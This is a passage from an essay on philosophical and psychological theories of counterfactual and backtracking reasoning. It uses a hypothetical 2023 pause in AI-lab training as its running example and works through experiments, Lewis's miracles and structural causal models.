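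The philosopher Eric Hiddleston's minimal-network theory instead keeps the causal rules intact and changes as few facts as those rules allow. If Bob had not shot, Anne cannot have given the signal, since Bob always shoots when she does. So Chuck does not shoot either, and Dan lives. The theory requires backtracking here, because what happens to Dan after Bob's decision depends on what we assume Anne did before it.

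The early experiments gave conflicting results. In 2005 the psychologists Steven Sloman and David Lagnado told participants that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D had definitely occurred. Gerstenberg and colleagues report that 80 per cent answered that D would still have occurred if B had not, and 79 per cent that A would still have occurred. With more concrete stories the figures were 78 and 81 per cent. In both versions, about four in five participants did not reason backwards from the absence of B to the absence of A.

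*Two causal theories of counterfactual conditionals* (Rips, 2010) reports less clear-cut results from four experiments with imaginary machines. In one machine, components A and B both had to operate for C to operate. When asked whether A would have operated if C had not, about half of the participants said yes. The pruning theory predicts that everyone would say yes, while the minimal-network theory predicts that they would say no, because A might have been the component that stopped. Neither theory correctly predicted the answers to backtracking questions in the first three experiments.

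The "yes" answers in that experiment are also hard to interpret. Grosu and colleagues point out that some participants may have supposed that B had stopped and A had carried on, in which case they would have changed the past and still answered yes.

### Explaining the antecedent

Whether people backtrack may depend on how they explain the supposed event. Edwards and Rips (2012) tested this in *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences* by varying a few words in the question. They described eight machines to 32 students at Northwestern University. Each machine had four components arranged like the firing squad, with A driving B and C, which in turn drove D. All four were operating. One group supposed that a component, such as B, "had not operated" and said whether each of the others would have operated. The other group supposed that it "had failed".

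Edwards and Rips scored "would have operated" as 1, "might or might not have" as 0 and "would not have operated" as −1. On the questions where the two theories disagree, a lower score means more backtracking. The average on these questions was −0.27 for "had not operated" and 0.17 for "had failed". When the students explained their answers, those who read "had not operated" reasoned back from a component to its causes in 65 per cent of cases, for example by saying that B could not have been off unless A was off too. Those who read "had failed" did so in 32 per cent.

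The averages were similar, −0.25 and 0.27, in a second experiment with 32 other students, who also chose the best explanation of why the component had stopped. Their answers depended heavily on how reliable the machine was. When A always made B operate, they tended to infer that A had stopped as well, but when A only usually did, they tended to assume that A was still running and say that the connection had not worked that time.

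Edwards and Rips concluded that people explain the antecedent to themselves and use the explanation to work out the rest. "Failed" suggests that the component itself broke, which gives no information about its causes. But even the students who read "failed" chose explanations that respected the machine's rules more often than ones in which something had broken or interfered (61 against 27 per cent), which fits this account less well. In the journal article that followed, *Inference and Explanation in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2013), they again found that answers depended on the wording and on whether the causes worked always or only usually.

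"Had the labs paused" resembles "had not operated" because it doesn't indicate a cause. "Had the chief executives lost their nerve in late March" is more like "had failed" because it places the cause inside the labs, just before the pause. The finding about reliability also suggests that people who think competition made a pause impossible would be more willing to imagine a different past than people who think it only made a pause unlikely. Edwards and Rips did not ask about companies, so this prediction is untested.

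### The order of the questions

Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed that the conflicting studies also differed in the order of their questions. Sloman and Lagnado always asked about the effect, D, before the cause, A, whereas Rips and Edwards let participants answer in any order, and most began with the cause. Perhaps thinking about the cause first led people to backtrack.

Gerstenberg and colleagues began with a replication in which they asked 40 people recruited online 72 questions each about the machines, using the "had not operated" wording. The average answers correlated closely with the original ones, at 0.92. For a fully reliable machine that needed both B and C to drive D, 24 of the 40 people backtracked on the questions about B, and 8 answered as the pruning theory implies.

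They then recruited 320 people, showed each person one machine, and fixed the order of the questions. Half answered about A, then C, then D, and the other half answered in reverse. Some machines needed both B and C to drive D, while others needed only one of them. Participants supposed that B was off if every component was running, and that B was on if nothing was running. The table shows how many people gave a full set of answers that fits each theory.

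| Order of questions | Minimal-network theory (backtracks) | Pruning theory (keeps the past) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first (A, C, D) | 36 of 160 | 42 of 160 | 82 of 160 |
| Effect first (D, C, A) | 15 of 160 | 68 of 160 | 77 of 160 |

The order also changed people's verdicts on the outcome. In the machine most like the firing squad, where everything was running and either B or C was enough to drive D, the average answer about D was 0 when the cause came first and 0.5 when the effect came first, even though the machine and the supposition were the same. If this applies to the running claim, someone's verdict on H could depend on whether we had first asked them why the labs paused.

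Gerstenberg and colleagues concluded that most people do not backtrack when nobody asks them about causes. Of the 160 participants who considered the effect first, only 15 gave a full set of backtracking answers, which supports this conclusion. But only 68, fewer than half, consistently held the past fixed, and the answers of about half of all participants fitted neither theory.

The researchers suspected that people think about one part of a machine at a time. Someone might say that D would still have run, infer that C must have been running to drive it, and notice a problem only on reaching A. If A was on, B should have been on too, and if A was off, nothing explains why C was running. Answers about A were the least definite, which fits this suspicion. People who argue about a pause may also have no complete history in mind until somebody asks for one.

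### Making sense of what someone has said

In the studies above, researchers asked people whether a consequent was true. But in conversation, someone usually asserts the whole conditional, and the listener tries to make sense of it. Han, Jiménez-Leal and Sloman (2014), in *Conditions for Backtracking with Counterfactual Conditionals*, proposed that people backtrack if and only if they must do so to make the asserted conditional true.

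Their first experiment used seven everyday stories. In one, John is at a birthday party, and Abby tells Bonnie, "If John weren't drinking alcohol, then he wouldn't have brought a gift." Drinking does not cause people to bring gifts, so the remark makes sense only if we suppose that John is not at the party, which would explain why he neither drank nor brought a gift. The comparison remark, that if John weren't drinking he wouldn't act wildly, makes sense without that assumption. The researchers asked 128 people whether the speaker wanted the listener to assume that John was not at the party. About 40 per cent of answers were yes for remarks like the one about the gift, compared with under a third for remarks like the one about acting wildly.

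Han and colleagues checked whether the result could arise because the gift is a better clue to the party than wild behaviour is. They asked 109 other people how likely the common cause was to be absent if the consequence was absent. Across the stories as a whole, people judged this slightly less likely for the remarks that had produced more backtracking, so the strength of the clue cannot explain the result.

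In another experiment, 73 students at Brown University considered an abstract machine with parts A, B and C. Nothing in the machine was running, and the students had to accept that if B were running, C would be running. When A was the only thing that could connect B and C, 25 of 37 students inferred that A would be running. When B could drive C directly, 23 of 36 said that A would not be running.

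These results show a tendency, which is weaker than "if and only if", since most answers were no even for remarks like the one about the gift. Another experiment, with 97 people, tested something slightly different. Abby says that if she were buying a certain toy, it would mean that her son's birthday was approaching. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave an average of 3.45 to the idea that she wanted her listener to assume the toy was available, and 1.95 to the idea that she wanted the listener to assume it was Christmas. But the toy may well be available in the actual world, so someone who assumes that it is fills in a detail of the past without necessarily changing anything.

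The same distinction applies to "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, then someone else would have," a well-known example that Han and colleagues discuss. They hold that it requires backtracking, because its truth depends on earlier causes such as public anger that other potential killers shared. But if a second gunman was waiting in Dallas, the sentence is true without any change to the past. Hendrycks's view that other companies would have kept going if some had paused likewise depends on what the other companies were really doing in the spring of 2023, and we can look for evidence of that without imagining a different 2022.

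Other claims about a pause do resemble the remark about the gift. One example is "Had the labs paused, Congress would have passed a strict AI law that summer." A pause does not obviously cause a law, so a listener who wants to make sense of the claim may suppose that something had alarmed both the labs and Congress. The listener has then imagined a different past, although the speaker never mentioned an alarm. "Had the labs paused, their next models would have come out later" doesn't require this, since stopping work on the models delays them.

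### How much of the past people change

Someone who decides to backtrack still has to choose which earlier events to change. Grosu and colleagues showed participants short animated stories about a box that lights up when the right blocks are on it, and analysed the answers of 36 adults. One box lit up only when a green block and a purple block were both on it. Participants saw it lit with both blocks in place, then had to suppose that the light was off and choose between a picture with only the green block on the box and one with no blocks. Removing one block is enough to turn off the light, so the picture with no blocks contains an unnecessary change.

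Participants chose the picture with fewer changes 96.3 per cent of the time when they reasoned forwards, from a change in a block to the state of the light, but 56.5 per cent of the time when they reasoned backwards, from the light to the blocks. When reasoning backwards, they still preferred the smaller change if only one block affected the light, but their choices were no better than chance if two did. The researchers suggest that people may find it hard to keep two causes in mind, or may treat the blocks as a single unit. Both pictures showed a changed past, so we cannot tell from this experiment how often people would backtrack unprompted.

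If people treat historical causes similarly, they will often imagine more changes than a pause requires. Competition, investors' impatience and weak rules all helped keep the labs working in 2023, and removing one might have been enough for a pause. A person who imagines what led to a pause could easily remove all three. The imagined world would then be much safer than ours for reasons that have little to do with the six-month pause in training.

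### Is keeping the past the default?

The experiments give good support to Lewis's view that context affects the reading, since people answered differently depending on the wording, the order of the questions and what they had to make sense of. Von Kügelgen and colleagues read the evidence the same way. The experiments give weaker support to his view that people ordinarily hold the past fixed. Sloman and Lagnado's participants mostly did, and more of Gerstenberg and colleagues' participants did when asked about the effect first. But people who read the neutral phrase "had not operated" often backtracked.

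Lewis could reply that the question "Would A have operated if B had not?" already prompts people to backtrack. That is plausible, and it would explain why the order mattered. But if every context in which people change the past counts as special, no experiment could show that keeping the past fixed is not the default. The fairest test is to ask only about later effects and not mention earlier causes. The participants who considered D first came closest to this, and they leaned towards keeping the past fixed but were far from unanimous.

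In *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, Navarre, Quillien and colleagues later reanalysed the 320 participants' answers and explained them differently. They compared several computational models of how people might have reached those answers. The models built on earlier work such as that of Lucas and Kemp, who distinguish imagining that someone changed a thing from imagining that one had observed it to be different. The best model, which also did best on data held back from the fitting, assumes that people always backtrack and that, about two-thirds of the time, they treat their previous answers as settled facts about the imagined world.

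In this model, people often trace the change to something the experimenter never mentioned, so the second assumption does not contradict Lewis as directly as it seems to. Someone asked to suppose that Bob did not shoot might decide that he ignored the order, and would then say that Anne still gave the signal and Dan still died, as on Lewis's standard reading. We cannot tell from these answers whether people imagine a small miracle in Bob's brain or an ordinary cause they weren't told about.

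These studies all used small machines with stated rules or very short stories about everyday life. Nobody can state the rules of the AI industry so exactly, and many people already have opinions about whether it should have paused. The studies therefore don't directly show that people discussing a pause also change their reading with the wording and with the question they consider first, though this is a reasonable inference.

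A claim about a pause depends much more on how far back the imagined change goes than on whether the executive changed course because of a miracle or a phone call from a worried friend in late March. The open letter, the rivals and the weak rules stay the same in either case. Navarre and colleagues suggest that people stop backtracking when they reach something their picture of the situation does not explain. Someone who thinks of a lab simply as its chief executive can therefore stop at a change of mind, while someone who thinks the chief executive answers to investors who are watching rival labs has to ask what changed the investors or the rivals, and may end up imagining a different 2021.

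## How early the imagined history must change

For a pause to start on 1 April 2023, some earlier events, mostly in March, would have to differ from what happened, so even a reading of the counterfactual that keeps the past fixed must change the last part of it. A change a few days before the pause may be enough if one lab stops, but if several labs stop together, the change may have to come weeks or months earlier, and the reading then begins to resemble backtracking.

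### The transition period

Lewis allowed a transition period just before the time of the antecedent, in which the imagined world departs from ours, and he accepted that the immediate past then depends on the present. Requiring the two worlds to be identical until that time would have kept the whole past fixed, but it would have meant sudden jumps, such as the match travelling a foot in no time.

A few philosophers would rather accept the jump. Dorr (2016) shows the consequences in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*. Suppose a man was in his kitchen from eleven until one. If he had started driving to Princeton at noon, then on this view he would have been in the kitchen at every moment before noon and in his car at noon, and the shock would probably have made him crash. Further miracles could keep him calm and fill the vacuum he leaves in the kitchen. But if someone was filming the kitchen,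 another miracle would have to change the footage from 11.59 to show an empty room. A pause without a transition period would be just as strange. Engineers who were training a model at one minute to midnight would find the machines idle at midnight, and nobody would remember giving the order to stop.

Lewis hoped that nothing very definite was true about the transition period. It may go in many ways, so perhaps no true counterfactual describes it in detail. He had a special reason to hope so, because on his theory one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose a chief executive approved a training run on 30 March and it began on 1 April. If it were true that the executive would not have approved the run had it not begun, the start would count as a cause of the approval two days earlier. Lewis could avoid this by saying that the executive might still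 have approved the run and then cancelled it.

Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, objected that some definite things are true about the transition. Adlai Stevenson lost the November 1952 US presidential election to Dwight Eisenhower. If Stevenson had been president in February 1953, he would have won that election. A theory that keeps everything the same until February implies instead that Eisenhower would still have taken office in January, so Stevenson's obituaries would have called him Eisenhower's successor. Lewis's theory avoids this absurdity because the small miracle that makes Stevenson president has to come before the election. But the past then depends on the present over three months.

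Bennett granted that Lewis could still avoid backward causation. If Eisenhower's inauguration had not occurred, he might have won the election and died in December, so his victory does not depend on his inauguration. But Bennett denied that this rescued the ordinary belief that the past does not depend at all on what happens now. Đorđević and Ostojić go further in *Transition Periods and Miracles*, arguing that Lewis's theory would do better without small miracles or transition periods.

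Greene (2020), in *Historical counterfactuals, transition periods and the constraints on imagination*, argues that in historical cases one cannot leave the transition from the actual past to the imagined change entirely vague, as Lewis suggested doing, or treat the change simply as an intervention from outside. She considers three ways of constraining imagination: making only limited changes, changing only important people's decisions, and letting evidence restrict what one may imagine. She concludes that such limits are ultimately problematic, though imagination can still be useful.

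The vagueness can matter for a pause because the way a lab decides to stop can affect how easily it resumes. A chief executive who stops training on a private impulse can resume on another, but one who stops after promising the board a safety review will find it harder to resume before the review is finished. We can leave the last days of March vague if H happens in both histories. If it happens in only one, whether H would have happened had the lab paused has no definite answer until we say more about how the decision came about.

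### An early change or a late one

Lewis's priorities conflict over when the imagined history should diverge from ours. An earlier miracle can often be smaller, because ordinary causes have more time to bring about the supposed change, but a later miracle preserves more of actual history. Bennett gives the example of supposing that twice as many Jews had lived in Germany in 1933. Only a big miracle could double that population overnight, so the closest worlds must have diverged from ours many years earlier.

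When any of several small changes would be enough, Lewis has to choose the latest, which can give odd results. Bennett borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock. A coat hung in a cloakroom overnight and was still there at noon. Several people had a chance to take it, some last night and others this morning, and a tiny miracle in any one of their brains would have led that person to steal it. Lewis's ranking implies that if the coat had been gone by noon, it would have been stolen this morning. Bennett finds this plainly wrong, since a theft last night was just as possible. Likewise, if one executive had come close to proposing a pause in February and another in mid-March, Lewis would have to choose the March proposal only because it came later.

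Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, describes a similar difficulty for his own account. To evaluate "if a fire had started in the forest at noon", he looks for the latest time at which a small event could have led to one. But suppose a camper had thrown away a lit cigarette somewhat earlier and nearly started a fire. Loewer is inclined to think that the fire would probably have started where the cigarette landed, and he suggests averaging over a longer interval. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, rewinds the world to a time when the antecedent had a reasonable probability.

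Bennett's own theory in 1984 used no miracles. It starts from the lawful worlds that are closest to ours at the time of the antecedent, and follows the laws forward and backward from there. It doesn't allow us to add separate facts about the past, so the previous day's quarrel matters only if it left traces at that time.

Bennett tried this on a version of Jim and Jack, with Mr D'Arcy as the proud man and Elizabeth as the angry friend. In the closest worlds where D'Arcy asks for a favour, he probably believes that they did not quarrel, while Elizabeth believes that they did. Working backwards, we infer that one of them has a faulty memory, rather than that there was no quarrel and Elizabeth would grant the favour. Bennett concluded that the original puzzle arises because people take account of D'Arcy's pride when they reason backwards and of Elizabeth's anger when they reason forwards, and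 that it has nothing to do with the direction of time.

In a 2011 note, Bennett called this theory "certainly false", though he still stood by most of the paper. According to Loewer, Bennett came to prefer an account on which the imagined history matches ours, or nearly does, until a "fork" shortly before the antecedent, and a "ramp" then leads from the fork to the antecedent. The fork may break a law of nature, but someone who saw only large-scale events would notice nothing astonishing. Bennett's diagnosis of the D'Arcy story is still useful for thinking about pauses, because it implies that we should settle which facts about March 2023 to keep before we reason in either direction.

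### Keeping the laws and changing the whole past

Dorr argues that no law of nature is broken in the imagined world. Given determinism, a different present requires either a broken law or a different past, so Dorr accepts that the imagined past does not exactly match the actual past. Lewis allows a broken law instead.

Lewis had doubted that a lawful world could stay close to ours for long and still contain a different decision, because small differences tend to grow. Dorr answers that we can make the initial difference as small as we need. In our best deterministic theories, the later state of a system varies continuously with its initial state. Write Φ(x, p) for the state that a world reaches x seconds after starting in state p, and d for the distance between two states. Then for any initial state p, any finite time T and any margin ε > 0, there is a region around p such that every p′ in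 it satisfies

> d(Φ(x, p′), Φ(x, p)) < ε for all x from 0 to T.

If the past is finite, some lawful worlds therefore stay as close to ours as we like until late March 2023. To argue that a lab also pauses in some of them, Dorr relies on the growth of small differences that worried Lewis. Worlds that are almost indistinguishable up to some moment can diverge quickly afterwards. A roulette ball can land on any number depending on differences too small to see before the spin, and Dorr thinks the firing of neurons is similarly sensitive. He admits that a proof is a long way off, and he relies partly on a conjecture from statistical mechanics that he considers well supported.

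His main argument for keeping the laws concerns Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a true law of nature. If Lewis is right, a law would have been broken if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern. If that law was Frank's, he would have devoted his whole career to a mistake. Frank could also console himself after any foolish act, since his life's work would have been wrong if he had acted otherwise.

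Keeping the laws has a similar drawback, but Dorr thinks it is easier to accept. He imagines Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with the laws, guarantee that there is no glass on her lectern. On Dorr's view, if a glass had been there, she would have been wrong. This is hardly surprising, since her claim was about that lectern. A law can be simple enough for someone to believe and defend, but a description of the early universe that settles where a glass stands would need an absurd number of decimal places.

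Loewer keeps the laws too, but uses probabilities. Let M(t) be the large-scale state of the world at time t, including temperatures and densities in small regions but not the position of every particle. On his account, "If I were to decide D at t, the probability of B would be x" is true when P(B | M(t) and D) = x. The probabilities come from statistical mechanics and the past hypothesis. In *Time and Chance*, Albert likewise tries to explain in physical terms why people can influence only the future. Loewer's *New Probabilistic Account of Counterfactuals* (2023) again uses objective probability instead of similarity between worlds.

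Dorr holds more of the past fixed than Albert and Loewer do. He keeps the approximate course of history, while they keep the large-scale present and the low-entropy beginning, and use present traces to determine what happened in between. Dorr objects that if Atlantis existed but left no trace, their approach implies that it probably would never have existed had he raised his arm. Loewer replies that raising an arm does not change the probability of Atlantis, which was already very low given the present state of the world. The disagreement could matter for a private conversation between two executives in 2021 that nobody recorded or remembers, but it hardly matters for investments, laws or products, because they leave many traces.

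Some philosophers deny that we must choose between keeping the laws and keeping the past. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) argues that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated and the initial conditions would have been the same, provided we hold fixed whatever does not causally depend on your choice. In *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, Holguín and Teitel argue that the dispute comes from ignoring how much counterfactuals vary with context.

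### Differences nobody could have noticed

Dorr and Loewer do not adopt the backtracking reading, at least in the sense that matters for a pause, even though on their view the past differs "all the way back". In the lawful world where a chief executive decides to stop, some particles in 1923 were in very slightly different places, but the newspapers of 2022 are the same, and the labs have the same investors and face the same weak rules. A backtracking reading changes things that people at the time would have known about, such as an accident or a new licensing law.

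Public history can also differ without any difference in the distant past. Suppose a small miracle in 2022 makes an engineer overlook a fault, and the resulting accident frightens the labs into pausing a year later. The newspapers of 2022 would then differ from ours, although everything in 1923 would be the same.

| Imagined history | Laws of nature | Particles in 1923 | Newspapers in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
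| A small miracle in March 2023 | Broken once | Exactly the same | The same |
| Laws kept, approximate past kept | Kept | Very slightly different | The same |
| An accident in 2022, begun by a small miracle | Broken once | Exactly the same | Different |
| An accident in 2022, with the laws kept | Kept | Very slightly different | Different |

Only the last column makes much difference to what we should expect after the pause, so someone who wants to know whether a pause would have averted H does not need to settle the dispute about miracles. Loewer adds that the invisible differences give nobody control over the past, since nobody knows which particles would have been elsewhere.

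Some antecedents require visible changes to the past, even when we keep as much of it as we can. Dorr imagines that a comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon. In fact, all the big comets were too far away, so one of them would have had to be on a different course for weeks or even years. He thinks the history of the Earth could still have been approximately the same, if a series of unlikely events had stopped astronomers from noticing the comet.

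In another of Dorr's examples, Fred tells Mary over the phone that he would hug her if he were there. A freak gust of wind could carry him to her in a world that obeys the laws of nature and stays close to ours until the last moment, but it would probably leave him too frightened to hug anyone. Dorr prefers a history that changes somewhat earlier and gets Fred there in an ordinary way.

### Several labs at once

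A pause by several labs makes Fred's problem more serious. Suppose the leading labs are three companies in different cities, and all three actually carried on in April 2023. Suppose also that nothing one chief executive did in the last few days of March would have persuaded the other two to pause. The comparison below applies Lewis's ranking to joint decisions of this kind, which he did not discuss.

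The first imagined history, the coincidence, matches actual history until the evening of 30 March. Then a few extra neurons fire in each of the three executives' brains, and each decides alone to stop for six months. The second, the meeting, departs from actual history on 1 March, when a few extra neurons fire in one executive's brain. That executive invites the others to talk, and through ordinary causes they meet, argue and vote to stop from 1 April.

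Suppose the three firings in the coincidence count as a few small miracles. We then go through Lewis's priorities in order:

1. Neither history contains a big miracle, so they are level on the most important priority.
2. The coincidence matches actual history perfectly for about a month longer, so it is closer.
3. The meeting contains one small miracle instead of three, but this comes too late to help, because perfect match ranks higher.
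4. Approximate resemblance after the pause counts for little or nothing, and could not change the result anyway.

The closest world is then one where three rival labs pause on the same day for no shared reason. None has promised the others anything, and each is surprised by the others' decision.

Suppose the three firings count together as one big, widespread miracle. The coincidence then fails on the most important priority, and its extra month of perfect match cannot make up for that. The meeting is therefore closer than the coincidence, and also closer than a world with no miracle, which never matches ours perfectly. But 1 March was only an example, and the second priority still favours the latest date from which a small change would lead to a joint pause. If talks that began as late as 10 March would have succeeded, the closest world with a meeting is one where it began that day.

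Lewis's text leaves unclear whether the three firings count as a big miracle or as small ones. He described a big miracle as "a multitude of little miracles, spread out and diverse". The firings are spread out, but there are only three and they are all of one kind. Bennett also reports that Lewis later told him he no longer stood by the "spread out" part. On balance, this favours counting the firings as small miracles, and so favours the coincidence. The case changes if the pause also needs a dozen directors to change their minds, a computer to fail and a contract to vanish, since these violations are more numerous and more varied.

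That result is uncomfortable because hardly anyone who says "had the labs paused" has three unconnected changes of mind in mind. Lewis's later remarks about quasi-miracles count against it if the laws allow for chance and three rivals' sudden agreement is remarkable enough to be a quasi-miracle. But it is unclear how remarkable a coincidence has to be to qualify.

The accounts that hold the laws of nature fixed make the meeting easier to defend. Dorr can treat the coincidence, like the gust of wind, as physically possible but something we have no reason to imagine when a more ordinary route is available. Loewer looks for the latest time at which an event about as probable as a single decision could have led to the antecedent. He supposes that all the decisions open to a person at a given moment are equally likely. If each executive could either stop or carry on, the probability of three independent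 decisions to stop would be one in eight, and of ten, about one in a thousand. The more labs we include, the more reason we have to look further back, to a time when one decision could have started talks.

The choice affects what happens after 1 April. If the labs pause by coincidence, an executive who resumes in May breaks no agreement, and the other two may follow at once, though supposing a six-month pause rules this out until October. If they agree to pause at a meeting, they must discuss what they are stopping and how they will check on one another, and they may keep some of these arrangements in October. If those arrangements would have prevented H, only the meeting averts H.

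### From days to months

Even on a non-backtracking reading, imagining a pause by one lab may require changing a few days of earlier history. Imagining a joint pause may require changing as much earlier history as the labs would have needed to reach agreement. If a joint body with the power to stop training had already existed and had rejected a pause by one vote in late March, changing one vote would have been enough. Without such a body, the imagined history must first include someone bringing the labs together.

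The open letter is dated nine days before the end of March. If the labs could have agreed to pause in that time, the imagined history can include the same letter and differ only in how they responded to it. If they needed longer, the change has to come before the letter. The letter might then have been different or never written, and the labs' decision to talk cannot have been a response to it. If governments had imposed the pause through a new law, the change would probably have to come even earlier.

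None of this justifies imagining the labs as less competitive or more cautious from the start. A non-backtracking history of the pause can therefore include a frightening accident in 2022 only if no smaller change in early 2023 could have brought the labs to an agreement.

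## How the two readings give opposite verdicts

A pause by several labs may require a change weeks or months before April 2023, and a change that early has time to affect other things too. Whether it affects H depends on the causal relationships between the events. Structural causal models make this easier to check because we have to write every assumption as an equation. The pause models below are far too simple for us to infer from them what would really have happened, but they show how two people who accept the same equations can still disagree about whether a pause would have averted H.

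### Pearl's three steps

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable and a set of background conditions, which are inputs whose causes the model leaves out. Once we know the background conditions, we can use the equations to work out everything else. Each equation runs from causes to effect. Rain appears in the equation for wet grass because rain wets grass, but wetting the grass with a hose does not make it rain.

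Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a model with three variables, X, Y and Z, and three background conditions, written here as u₁, u₂ and u₃:

- X = u₁
- Y = X + u₂
- Z = X + Y + u₃

Suppose that X was 1, Y was 2 and Z was 2, and we want to know what Z would have been if Y had been 3. Pearl's method has three steps:

1. Abduction: work out the background conditions from what happened. Here u₁ = 1, u₂ = 1 and u₃ = −1.
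2. Action: replace the equation for Y with Y = 3, and leave the other equations alone.
3. Prediction: work through the altered equations with the same background conditions. X is still 1, so Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

The action step is the intervention, and it plays the same role as Lewis's small miracle. Pearl thought these miracles were elusive and preferred what he called "principled minisurgeries" on the equations. After the surgery, Y no longer depends on X, so changing Y gives us no reason to change X. Only Z, which comes after Y, can be different.

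### Keeping the equations

Von Kügelgen and colleagues wanted an equally exact method for backtracking. Their method leaves all the equations in place and changes the background conditions instead. If Y is to be 3, then X + u₂ must be 3, so u₁ or u₂ or both must differ from their actual values. Here are three of the infinitely many ways to do it:

| What we change | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
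| Only u₂ | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Only u₁ | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Both, equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

Changing only u₂ gives the same answer as the intervention because u₂ affects only Y and the variables downstream of Y. Changing u₁ raises X, which adds to Z directly as well as through Y, so part of the rise in Z does not come from Y being 3.

To get a single answer, or an average, we have to say how plausible each change is. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do this with a backtracking conditional, P(u\* | u), which is the probability of each imagined set of background conditions u\* given the actual set u. The calculation again has three steps. First, we discard every pair of actual and imagined backgrounds that doesn't fit both what happened and the antecedent. Then we get a probability for each imagined background by adding up the probabilities of the remaining pairs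 that include it. Finally, we run the original equations on those backgrounds.

Suppose the probabilities follow bell curves centred on the actual values, with variance σ₁² for u₁ and σ₂² for u₂. If r = σ₁²/σ₂², the average value of Z is

> 3 + r/(1 + r).

If both conditions could have differed equally easily, r is 1 and the average is 3.5. If u₁ could hardly have differed, r is close to 0 and the average is nearly 3, as with the intervention. If u₂ could hardly have differed, the average approaches 4.

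Closeness to what happened need not be the only consideration. The more general formula that von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest also takes account of how likely an imagined background was in the first place:

> P(u\* | u) is proportional to P(u\*)^α × exp(−β d(u\*, u)).

Here d is the distance between the two backgrounds. A larger α favours backgrounds that were likely anyway, and a larger β favours those close to what actually happened. At one extreme, we could ignore what happened and use only the usual probabilities. If each background condition is usually around 0 and equally variable, Z would then average 4.5 when Y is 3. That is a reasonable forecast for a new case, but it ignores that u₃ was −1 in this one. Someone who judges a pause in 2023 only by how pauses in other industries usually turn out similarly ignores the actual conditions in 2023.

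### Later methods and the choice of weights

Later researchers have proposed several ways to choose among the imagined backgrounds. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, look for the smallest change to the background that makes the antecedent true. In the example above, with distance measured in the ordinary way, their rule changes u₁ and u₂ equally and gives Z = 3.5. They designed the method for cases where the evidence leaves several actual backgrounds possible, as it surely does for the AI industry in 2023. In such cases, the method moves each possible background to the nearest one that satisfies the antecedent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that preferring the smallest change is a modelling choice and does not follow from keeping the equations.

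De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, separate two decisions that a single set of weights combines. We first decide which background conditions may change at all, and then how plausible each change is. In their reworking of the same example, Z is 3 if only u₂ may change and 4 if only u₁ may change. If everything may change, u₃ also becomes uncertain, although changing it does nothing to make Y equal 3.

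Things that depend on a background condition can still change when that condition is held fixed. De Aguas and Jullum also used census data to ask what would have had to differ for a computer model to classify low earners as high earners. When they let only the background condition for education change, education was higher in nearly all of the successful alternatives. Working hours also rose in about 77 per cent of them, and occupation changed in about 63 per cent, because both depend on education. Similarly, someone who changes only the law in an imagined 2022 may still have to change investment, hiring and much else.

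In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023), Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues applied backtracking to neural networks that generate images. Thicker handwritten digits in their data tend to be brighter, so when they ask what a digit would have looked like had it been brighter, the result is also thicker. They also point out that the most likely alternative changes only the background conditions that help bring about the antecedent. Backtrackers therefore have a reason to keep fixed any event of 2022 that had no bearing on whether the labs paused.

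None of these methods gets the weights from the data. Observations can show how often different backgrounds occur but, as de Aguas and Jullum note, generally not which imagined background to pair with the actual one. They recommend trying a range of weights when no choice is clearly best.

### How much of the actual world people carry over

Lucas and Kemp had earlier used a similar idea to describe how people reason. Their model has a stability parameter, s, between 0 and 1. With probability s, a background condition in the imagined world is a copy of the actual one. Otherwise, it takes a fresh value according to its usual probabilities. We get Pearl's method if s is 1 and we treat the antecedent as an intervention, and we ignore the actual world if s is 0.

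In their main example, someone cooks bacon, which sets off a smoke alarm, which disturbs the neighbours. Bacon is cooked 90 per cent of the time, and when it is, it sets off the alarm 90 per cent of the time, depending on such things as air currents. Today all three events happened. Would bacon still have been cooked if the alarm had been silent?

Let s be 0.5. The probability of bacon in the imagined world is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and the same calculation gives 0.95 for air currents that carry smoke to the alarm. If somebody disabled the alarm, its silence is not evidence about breakfast, so the probability of bacon stays at 0.95. If we merely suppose that the alarm was silent, either there was no bacon, with probability 0.05, or there was bacon but the air currents didn't carry smoke to the alarm, with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The probability of bacon is therefore 0.0475/0.0975,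 or about 0.49.

Lucas and Kemp tested the model in six experiments with stories about hormones in mice. Its predictions across all six correlated at 0.95 with people's average judgments, compared with 0.21 for Pearl's method, and the best value of s was 0.53. The comparison is a little unfair to Pearl's method, which doesn't account for people guessing. Allowing for guessing made its errors much smaller, but they were still more than twice as large as those of Lucas and Kemp's model.

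People were more likely to say that a hormone's cause would still have been present when they were told the hormone was missing because of a special diet than when they were told only that it was absent. As in Edwards and Rips's study, people usually backtracked when they weren't told how the change came about.

A newer test suggests that s varies a good deal from person to person. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues asked 47 students for 56 judgments each about a more complicated set of hormones. Lucas and Kemp's model was one of the two that fitted best, but the median s was only about 0.26. Some students relied heavily on what had actually happened, and about a fifth hardly took it into account. The model matched the average counterfactual judgments well, with a correlation of about 0.95, but matched individuals' judgments much less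 well, at 0.64. If people think about history this way, two people could agree about what causes what and still differ on a pause because one keeps more of what actually happened in 2023 than the other.

### Pause model 1: an alarm

Suppose that some event, such as a dangerous near miss, could have alarmed both the labs and legislators before April 2023. The alarm would have led the labs to pause and legislators to pass safety rules. Only the rules would have prevented H. Write A for the alarm, P for the pause, S for the safety rules and H for the harm, with 1 for "happens" and 0 for "does not happen":

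- A = u
- P = A
- S = A
- H = 1 − S

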